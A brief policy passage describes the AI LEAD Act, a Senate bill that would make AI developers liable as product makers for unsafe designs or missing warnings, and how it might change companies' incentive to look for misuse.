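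US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over unsafe designs or missing warnings. The bill addresses how companies build their systems rather than how they monitor customers. It could still weaken their reason to avoid looking for misuse, because a developer would be liable for a dangerous design whether or not its staff had read the conversation that led to the injury.
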